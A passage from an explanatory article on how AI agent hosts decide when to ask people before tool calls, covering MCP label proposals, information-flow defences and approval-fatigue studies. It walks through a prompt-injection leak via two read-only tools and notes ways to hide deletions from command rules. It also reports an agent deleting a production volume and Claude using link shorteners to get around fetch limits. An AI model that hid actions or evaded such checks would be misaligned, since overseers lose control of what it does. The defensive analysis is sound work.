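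In that mode, commands on a short list can run without approval, and everything else needs it. A list of forbidden commands is weaker, because many commands can do the same thing. A host that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would also have to block `find` with its `-delete` option and every programming language that can delete a file.

Even a short list of viewing commands can expose credentials. Seqera's list includes `env`, which prints environment variables. Developers often store API tokens in these variables, so an agent could obtain one without asking a person. The agent at PocketOS found a credential in a similar way, by reading a file.

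The main weakness of such rules is that a command may not show the operation it performs. An agent can write a deletion into `cleanup.py` and then run `python cleanup.py`, which contains only the name of the program and a file name. The request to Railway could have been hidden just as easily. Railway's API normally receives both lookups and deletions as POST requests to one address, so a rule would have to search the request's text for a word such as `volumeDelete`. But `curl` can read that text from a file, and then the word isn't in the command. Short links also hide where they lead, and Anthropic found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

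Many users write rules that allow almost any command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent had rules for an interpreter, such as "any command starting with `python`". An interpreter can run any program the agent writes, so these rules allow nearly as much as a rule allowing every command. If all three figures are shares of active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode but applies them again when the user switches to another mode.

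People can write rules in ordinary language instead of listing every command. Cursor's *run modes* gives the example of requiring approval for every command that modifies resources in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. However, this instruction only makes Cursor's Auto-review mode more likely to block such a command. Having a model interpret the whole call also leads to different errors from those of fixed rules.

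### Computing the label when the agent makes the call

The server often has information about a call that the host lacks. GitHub has a record of whether a repository is public, and Railway can look up which environment a volume belongs to. *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), proposes letting the host request such information from the server. Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) are MCP's process for changing the standard.

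Under the proposal, a server marks a tool as supporting "resolution". Before the host calls the tool, it sends a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the arguments that the agent has chosen:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": { "query": "SELECT name FROM customers" }
  }
}
```

The server does not run the query. It returns the tool's definition with labels that fit this call:

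```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "destructiveHint": false }
  }
}
```

The host can now run the `SELECT` without a prompt. If the query were `DROP TABLE customers`, the server would return a destructive label and the host would ask a person before running it. Hosts that don't support resolution can still use the fixed label from `tools/list`, which describes the worst case. A host that would not have prompted can skip the extra request.

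Of the three remedies, this one accounts for arguments best without requiring the author to redesign the tool. It can also account for state and destination where the server can detect them. For `git push`, a server could return a different label for a public repository, although MCP's four fields have no value that means "public". For a deletion, it could check whether the volume is in use, but deleting a test volume and deleting a production volume would both still be labelled destructive. The user would learn the difference only if the server put it elsewhere in the definition, such as in the description.

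The server still writes these labels, so a dishonest server could falsify them too, as gyorgy points out. An accurate label can also be out of date by the time the call runs, because a person may take an hour to answer the prompt and the repository may have become public in the meantime. The server could reduce that risk by checking again when the call arrives and refusing to run it if the label has changed.

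The extra request also creates a privacy problem. MCP's specification recommends showing the user a call's arguments first, partly to keep confidential data from being sent by accident. But `tools/resolve` sends the same arguments to the server so the host can decide whether to show the user anything. If the agent has put a password in the query, the server has it before the user can refuse. A host could use `tools/resolve` only with servers it trusts with the data, but it would have to use worst-case labels for the others.

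Scripts also remain difficult, because a server that offers a shell would have to determine what `python cleanup.py` does before running it. The host's rules have the same problem. Resolution would not have affected the `curl` command at PocketOS unless Cursor's own terminal could have identified it as a deletion.

The proposal became a draft in February 2026, after one of MCP's maintainers agreed to sponsor it. One reviewer asked what a host should do if the resolved definition lists different arguments from the original, since the call the agent has prepared might then be invalid. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, still listed the proposal as a draft and treated labels that change between calls as an open question. The July specification describes `tools/list` and `tools/call` but not `tools/resolve`.

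Even if hosts adopt the proposal, the server won't have the user's original request. When it receives a call to cancel job 4127, it can look up the job's owner but can't determine whether that is the job the user meant by "my job". Because the proposal has the server return a full tool definition, the server could put the owner's name in the description and the host could show it in the confirmation prompt. The user could then see whether the job belonged to a colleague before deciding.

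## How individually harmless tools do harm together

Even a label computed for one call describes only that call. An agent can make several calls that each change nothing but together reveal a private email to a stranger. The risk comes from the combination of tools in the session, so no label on a single tool can show it.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all:

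- access to private data, such as email or files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data

The attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collects the private data and sends it out. The theft works only if the agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out. For example, the attacker can't instruct an agent that never reads untrusted content, or receive data from one that can't send it out.

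Of the three capabilities, the ability to send data out is the hardest to recognise. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request has it, even if the tool only loads an image, and that a link the user clicks can also send data out. One tool can also supply two capabilities. A mailbox contains private messages, and anyone who knows the address can send text to it. GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three, because it could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, read private repositories, and open pull requests that the public could see.

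Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw. Their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP) encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can fix a combination that the user put together. The MCP blog therefore calls the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". For example, GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of its users switch on. This mode stops the agent from sending data out through pull requests, but the agent could still send it out through a web-fetching tool from another server.

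### A leak through two read-only tools

Suppose a user has connected an agent to two servers. The mail server provides a tool called `search_emails`, and the other provides `fetch_page`, which downloads the web page at a given address. Both tools have accurate read-only labels. The user asks the agent for a summary of the week's messages about a contract.

1. The agent calls `search_emails`. One of the results comes from a stranger and contains planted instructions.
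2. The agent follows them and searches the mailbox again, this time for a confidential price.
3. The agent calls `fetch_page` with an address on the stranger's website, and the address contains the price.
4. The website returns an ordinary page, and the stranger reads the price in the site's log of requests.

Nothing in the mailbox has changed. A host that asks for approval only before destructive calls never asks here, and neither do Codex CLI and VS Code under their default rules. A host that asked before every open-world call would pause at the third step, but also at every ordinary web search.

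The read-only label on `fetch_page` is correct, but the request still sends out whatever the agent wrote in the address. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts every web request as outgoing data, including a plain GET. It cites some OpenAI agents that had read-only web access but still posted on a public wiki and contacted other agents.

Private data can also leak without an attacker. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails a colleague and gives the name of the appointment as the reason for the change. The user had approved the new time, but not the wording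 of the email.

### How common the ingredients are

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for the three capabilities in 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, which they collected from two public directories and one curated list. A language model read each tool's description and argument schema and proposed which capabilities it had, and three reviewers checked the proposals, which left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had a real host call each candidate, using planted test data where they could, and checked the logs to see whether the tool did what its description suggested.

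They confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent, spread over 370 servers.

| Confirmed capability | Tools |
|---|---|
| Brings in outside content only | 472 |
| Reads private data only | 391 |
| Sends data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Ninety-eight per cent of the confirmed tools had only one of the three capabilities needed for the theft, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would find almost none that could carry it out alone. But fifty tools drawn at random from the whole collection would include all three capabilities about 38 per cent of the time.

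People don't choose tools at random, so the real figure for those who connect fifty tools is probably higher. Someone who wants help with their correspondence will deliberately connect a mailbox and a web search. Many hosts also have a built-in shell, and a general command-running tool was one of the two tools that had all three capabilities. The census counted only tools that worked in the researchers' setup, so it may have missed some that needed an account or a particular system. It also did not examine which tools people actually use together, which matters most.

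### Marking the session

Willison advises users to avoid the combination, for instance by never giving the agent that reads their mail web access. This works, but it rules out many tasks people want agents for. The main alternative is to give the agent all three capabilities and track what it has read. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a reader's suggestion that once untrusted content has entered a session, the host should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first.

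A host could do this with two marks, both off when the session starts. It switches on "untrusted" when a tool returns text from outside, and "private" when a tool returns private data. While both are on, it asks the user before any call that could carry data out. In the mail example, the first search switches on both marks, so the host asks before `fetch_page` runs. A user who only looks up a recipe is never asked. The marks have to stay on because the text remains in the conversation and can influence everything the model outputs afterwards. The host also has to store the marks itself, because the July 2026 specification removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes.

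A useful session picks up both marks almost at once. After reading one email, the agent would need permission to open every web page for the rest of the day.

Information-flow control is a more precise version of the same idea, and it is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning published its mathematical basis in 1976. The system attaches labels to each piece of data instead of to the whole session. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something new from data *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels:

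- integrity: T only if both *x* and *y* are T, and otherwise U
- readers: readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules then decide which calls can run without a person's approval. Under the "trusted action" rule, a consequential call may run if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, came from trusted data. Under the "permitted flow" rule, data may be sent out if every recipient is allowed to read it. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these rules. So the agent may email a confidential file because the user asked it to, but after reading a stranger's message, it may email the file only to people who are allowed to read it.

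### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Labels alone don't solve the problem of a session becoming untrusted after one email, because the model that plans the next step has read the email. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by keeping the email from the planning model. According to *ToolFence* (2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python-like program before any tool runs. A restricted interpreter then executes the program and records where each value came from. If free text has to be read, a second, quarantined model reads it and returns structured values.

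For the contract summary, the program would search the mailbox, pass the results to the quarantined model and display its answer. The stranger's text could distort the summary but couldn't add a call to `fetch_page`, because the program would be complete before the message was opened.

CaMeL's main limitation is that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so it cannot carry out a request such as "do what the to-do list in this email says". The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, had to add this information to every tool description in its tests. In *ToolFence*'s tests, CaMeL was much slower than lighter defences.

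FIDES, a Microsoft design, relaxes the restriction. It also hides untrusted results from the planner, but the planner can open one, and its later actions then count as untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on FIDES and gave its planner the rules for each tool, so it can avoid opening results unnecessarily. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If an email lists ten chores, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who overlooks a planted eleventh chore approves that too.

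On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, an agent that asked before every consequential call completed 24.3 per cent of tasks without needing any approval. The share rose to 35.5 per cent with basic labels, 50.1 per cent with FIDES and 59.1 per cent with Prudentia. These figures come from runs without attacks, using o3-mini, an old OpenAI model.

### Flowsh: watching what a command does

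CaMeL and FIDES assume that each tool has a known effect, as `send_email` does. A shell has no such fixed effect, so Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, runs each command and watches it:

1. The command starts in a sandbox with the label of the agent's conversation.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command opens, and a proxy records every site it contacts. Flowsh adds their labels to the command's own label, which can only become stricter.
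3. Before a web request leaves, Flowsh checks it against the label so far. If the rules don't allow the request, Flowsh doesn't send it, and the agent can ask the user to approve a second attempt.
4. Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends. If they break a rule, the user accepts or rejects them all together.
5. The output and any changed files receive the final label. Flowsh stores the label with the file, so that it still applies in a new conversation next week.

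Flowsh handles requests and file changes differently because it can discard a change it has held back, but nobody can recall data that a website has received.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own, running each three times, and on 19 attacks built from those tasks. They simulated an ideal approver, who refused every call that came from an attack and allowed all others. They also ran everything without an approver.

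| Protection | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everything allowed) | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Coarse tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

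Coarse tracking treats every result from the shell as both untrusted and private, much like the marked session. Flowsh completed far more tasks than coarse tracking did, with fewer questions. On Terminal-Bench, a public set of 89 command-line tasks, it cut approvals from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, while the share of tasks completed fell from 77.5 to 67.8 per cent. Part of that drop is unrelated to security, because Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command ends, and some tasks need a server to keep running.

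For the attack column, the researchers assumed a worst case in which the attacker dictated everything the model output once planted text reached it. The 100 per cent is therefore not the rate at which GPT-6.2 Sol follows planted instructions. This assumption makes the zero for Flowsh more impressive, because the protection did not depend on the model ignoring the instructions.

Flowsh asks for approval or fails almost only when a task involves both untrusted and private data. It completed all 24 runs in which the data was either all trusted or all public, without asking anything. Of the other 27 runs, it completed 21 with an approver, at about 2.5 approvals each, and 6 without one. Tracking thus removes the needless questions, but a person must still decide the cases that Willison warned about. That person sees few other prompts first. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model in the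 runs with an approver, Flowsh's first question was about the attack itself.

Flowsh made tasks take 17 to 34 per cent longer, and it has two security gaps. Under the tested rules, a command that has read nothing but trusted data may send private data anywhere, so the calendar agent's email about the appointment would go out if the calendar counted as trusted. An administrator can remove that exception, but Flowsh would then prompt more often. Flowsh also depends on correct labels. Kim and colleagues set the file labels to suit each office task, and Flowsh gives a whole website one label, even a site like GitHub that carries text from millions of people.

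A dishonest tool can also defeat labels that the host works out from each call. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that secretly kept data from one call and released it during a later, permitted one. Nothing visible to the host linked the later call to the earlier data. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the tools are honest.

### Proposals for new labels

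A host that tracks data has to know which tools return private data, which return strangers' text and which can send data out. MCP's existing fields barely help. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, notes that no field marks sensitive data and that `openWorldHint` combines two separate risks, reading untrusted text and sending data away. Developers have proposed several additions:

| Proposal | What it would add | Stage |
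|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels on requests and results, including whether data is sensitive or private, came from outside or may be malicious, and its source | Draft |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | More labels on tools, for company governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561 | `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposals without draft status in March 2026 |
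| Discussion 2382 | `sensitiveHint`, `egressHint` (can send data out) and `reversibleHint` | Discussion |

SEP-1913, written by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, is the closest to information-flow control. Its labels travel with the data, and sensitivity can rise but never fall within a session. A server could label each item in a list of search results separately.

None of these proposals is part of MCP. The Tool Annotations Interest Group's charter, dated April 2026, lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts, and neither was in Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals on 28 November. The group can only make recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, it would normally start a working group, which would then take a proposal to the core maintainers. kapil8811 has already submitted a prototype Python library for SEP-1913 in *added initial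 scaffolding files with python ref SDK*.

### What would the host do differently?

MCP's maintainers have suggested five questions for judging new labels: what the host would do differently, whether the label is useful without trust in the server, whether a custom metadata field could work instead, whether the label helps with combinations of tools, and whether it is a hint or a contract.

Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, raised the first question about an early draft of what became SEP-1984, writing that it was unclear "exactly how a client would behave differently". If a label doesn't change what the host does, it gives server authors another field to fill in without making anyone safer.

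SEP-1913 offers a good way to limit the harm that tools can do in combination. When a tool returns a result marked private, the host can start asking a person before calls that send data out.

The host could use `egressHint` to decide which calls to stop, but only if the hint is defined broadly enough. Dumbris's examples are sending email, uploading files and publishing content. The developer of `fetch_page` could read that list and honestly set the hint to false, and the agent could still leak the confidential price through the tool. To prevent this, the definition would have to cover any request whose address or text the agent chooses. It would then also apply to web searches and to most of the tools that `openWorldHint` already covers, but it would still separate `fetch_page` from `search_emails`, whose search terms go only to the company that stores the mail.

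`reversibleHint` doesn't address harm from combinations of tools. It can help a host decide about single calls. For example, a host could let an agent move files to the trash without asking, but still ask a person before the agent sends an email. `destructiveHint` handles that distinction badly. But whether an action is reversible can depend on how the agent performs it, as PocketOS found when its volume was deleted.

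Whether a label is a hint or a contract depends on how the host uses it. As with the existing fields, the host has to trust the server only when a label lets it skip asking the person. Flow tracking skips the question and lets data out when no mark forbids it, so the labels in SEP-1913 would have to be true for that purpose, which makes them contracts. A more cautious host would treat all unlabelled data as private and untrusted. The results for coarse tracking give an idea of how much this would limit the agent, with 35.3 per cent of tasks completed when nobody was there to approve.

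Doshi and colleagues accept that the labels are contracts and would make them compulsory. Every server would have to declare what its tools can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. A declaration could be "unsure", in which case the host would ask the user. A company could insist on certified labels for tools from outside suppliers. So far they have checked the scheme only in a formal model of the calendar agent, where an automated search found leaks without the rules and none with them.

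A company that runs both its hosts and its servers can add its own labels without waiting for a new standard, by putting them in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for custom data. The maintainers recommend this as a way to gather evidence before proposing a label for everyone. Other people's hosts will ignore those labels, but a host's developers or users can classify many tools themselves, since anyone who connects a mailbox knows that it holds private messages and text from strangers. Labels on individual results are harder to replace. When a search returns files from several repositories, the host can't determine which of them are private unless the server labels them.

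## Whether people judge permission prompts well

The last assumption behind asking first is that the person answering the prompt decides well. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people miss most of the dangerous commands when such commands are rare, and miss more of them as they answer more prompts.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was measuring their answers to the prompts.

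They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The gain could be larger if people look harder when a classifier has already removed most of the prompts.

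The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

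The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work, but people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that the classifier would become the default. Its post does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent is hard to interpret without that number. The testers' 13.6 per cent doesn't have this problem, because people who approve nearly everything are not refusing too much.

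Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game where players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), volunteers judged an agent's requests to send, share and buy things.

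| Setting | People | Share of requests that were dangerous or unauthorised | Share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's coding study | 1,053 testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% |
| Simulated day, with a prompt for every action | 34 participants | 39% (7 of 18) | 59.6% |
| Office requests, with a plain prompt | 20 participants | 50% | 45.0% |

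The tasks and the people differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap most likely exists because people who have just seen several bad requests expect another. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, and every third command was a threat. Real sessions are much more like Anthropic's, with long runs of harmless requests and perhaps one that matters.

### What people approve in ordinary use

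Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they judge prompts well, because if one call in a thousand were harmful, a perfect judge would approve 99.9 per cent. Anthropic compares it with the plans Claude presents for approval, 39 per cent of which users reject. People therefore push back when they have something they can judge. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they spot danger.

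The users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, about half had a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and in those it makes no difference how well the user would have judged a prompt.

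Many developers also say they don't look closely at the prompts they do answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67 per cent among less careful code reviewers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

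The survey listed seven types of action, so each developer had seven chances to answer "often". The share who answered "often" for any single type was lower, from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible. The developers reported their own behaviour, and the researchers didn't ask which actions they had already exempted from prompts.

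Seventy per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives a reason to doubt that warning people about agents will make them read the prompts.

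Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without looking closely, including destructive commands. Developers can return to a diff, which shows a change already made, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict what an action will do, often in the middle of other work. The action may also leave no trace in the code.

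People may become less attentive over time even when they have a diff to look at. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

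The agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate, because both increase with every review. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering a prompt while an agent waits. The study is consistent with approval fatigue but is weaker evidence of it than the fall in Anthropic's experiment.

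Researchers saw similar behaviour long before agents. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog that looks like familiar boilerplate. Two years later, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users attended to, or understood, the permissions listed when they installed an app. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design. Hossain and colleagues point out that agents add a further difficulty, because the information needed to judge a request may lie in something the agent did several steps earlier.

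### When a prompt is worth showing

Even a person who misses most harmful calls stops some of them, so a prompt can be worth the interruption. Whether it is depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the call would do harm
- *q*, the chance that the person catches a harmful call
- *L*, the loss if the harmful call goes through
- *C*, the cost of the interruption

Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the harm happens only if the person misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *C*. The prompt is worth showing when this is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

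*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

The reasoning is ordinary expected utility, which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz applied to the question of when software should step in to help its user. With invented numbers, and an interruption that costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, it gives these results:

| Call | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | $500 | $0.002 | No |
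| Delete a file, attentive user | 1 in 200 | 40% | $2,000 | $4.00 | Yes |
| Delete a file, tired user | 1 in 200 | 5% | $2,000 | $0.50 | Break-even |

The last two rows describe the same call with the same label. A host that decides from labels can partly estimate *p* and *L*, but *q* depends on the person and on what else the host has asked them that day.

People sometimes refuse calls they should have allowed, so *C* should include the effects of those refusals as well as the seconds spent reading. Players of the browser game blocked a routine command for clearing out build files 45 per cent of the time. Each wrong refusal delays the work and may make the user more likely to turn the prompts off.

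The rule treats each prompt separately, but every prompt leaves the person less attention for the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in a session. Ten are risky, and one in 100 of these would do harm. The other 90 are routine, and one in 10,000 of these would do harm. Over 1,000 such sessions, 109 calls would do harm, 100 of them risky and 9 routine. Suppose also that a person catches half of the harmful calls they see when there are ten prompts per session, but only a tenth when there are 100. All of these numbers are illustrative.

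| Policy | Prompts per session | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 109 |
| Ask about the risky calls | 10 | 50 | 59 |
| Ask about every call | 100 | 11 | 98 |

Asking about everything catches one more harmful call among the routine ones but misses forty more among the risky ones. To match the selective policy, people would have to keep catching at least 46 per cent of harmful calls while answering ten times as many prompts. The selective policy still does better when the catch rate falls less steeply. With catch rates of 17 and 5 per cent, the early and late figures from Anthropic's experiment, the selective policy lets 92 harmful calls through and asking about everything lets 104 through. The gap is much smaller in this case because people catch few harmful calls under either policy.

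An extra prompt is therefore worth showing only if *p* × *q* × *L* exceeds *C* plus the harm that the prompt will cause people to miss elsewhere. This missed harm is a hidden drawback of making hosts ask about every unlabelled tool.

It is uncertain how steeply *q* falls, and one experiment found no benefit from showing people fewer prompts. Yan had one group decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions in a simulated day, while another group saw only the ten that a model passed on. Both groups saw all seven actions that went beyond the task. The group with 18 prompts blocked 59.6 per cent of these, and the group with ten blocked 53.9 per cent. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't contradict the fall that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts.

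In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated fatigue over ten-task sessions. Attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions when the host never asked, 35 per cent when it asked about everything, and 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under this selective policy used actions it let through without a prompt, so the simulation supports selective prompting only if the host chooses the right actions to ask about. The ranking of the three policies also changed with the researchers' assumptions about fatigue.

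As agents improve, *p* falls, and *q* is likely to fall with it, because people get less practice at catching mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Prompts then remain worth showing only where *L* is very large. This may be why Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' results.

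### Whether the person sees what will run

An attentive person can still approve the wrong thing if the prompt doesn't match the call. In many hosts, the agent writes the description that the user reads, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can describe a harmful call as harmless. The call may also change after the user approves it but before it runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found that this was possible in four of the eight where they could measure it.

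Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property "consent integrity". The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen has to be the document that the person signs. For agents, it has four requirements:

- A trusted program outside the agent builds the prompt from the actual call.
- The prompt includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and what the call will destroy.
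- The agent cannot draw over the prompt or answer it.
- The approval is valid only for that exact call.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system along these lines. An approval goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends its call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot control.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard record with the tool, every argument and every recipient, and computes a digital fingerprint of it.
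3. The gateway builds an approval card from this record. The agent's own explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves the card on a phone, which signs the fingerprint.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them.

The fourth step, approving on a phone, gave no measurable benefit in the tests over a trusted dialog on the agent's own machine. But the tests did not include tampering with that machine's display, which is the danger a phone would protect against.

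The tests used 15 language models, rather than people, as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when given only the agent's description and 98 per cent when given the card. They also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong. People may gain less from the card because a tired user may not read any of it, whereas a model processes every line each time.

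An approval can also go out of date while the call stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an approval lapses if the target, the value or the relevant state changes. For example, if a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer permits the payment. This helps when an agent acts hours after it gets approval.

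A person may see the actual call and still not understand it. For example, the command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by an ID. Weng's prototype addresses this by translating commands into plain facts, such as that a command runs code from the internet. It labels anything it cannot interpret "uninspectable".

On 28,798 examples of normal commands, the prototype marked 87.0 per cent as uninspectable and would have prompted for 95.9 per cent. On a separate collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, it let 10.0 per cent through without a prompt, all involving programs on its trusted list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through, while a shorter one would catch more misuse but add prompts, wearing down the attention that the system depends on. Weng presents this trade-off as unavoidable for a program that checks only commands.

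*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design that runs a command before asking for approval, because the text of a command doesn't always show its effects. The approver sees a report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result. The report for `python cleanup.py`, for example, could list the files it deleted. The approver in this design is a language model, but a person could use the same kind of report.

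### Asking about less, and about something people can judge

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how 15 commercial and open systems seek approval. Most ask for approval of every command or call. Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code with its sandbox can run calls automatically inside a restricted area and ask only when a call would reach outside it.

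Hosts also reduce the number of prompts by learning from a user's earlier answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because these may reflect fatigue. If a host offers "always allow" after ten quick approvals, a careless approval may become a permanent rule.

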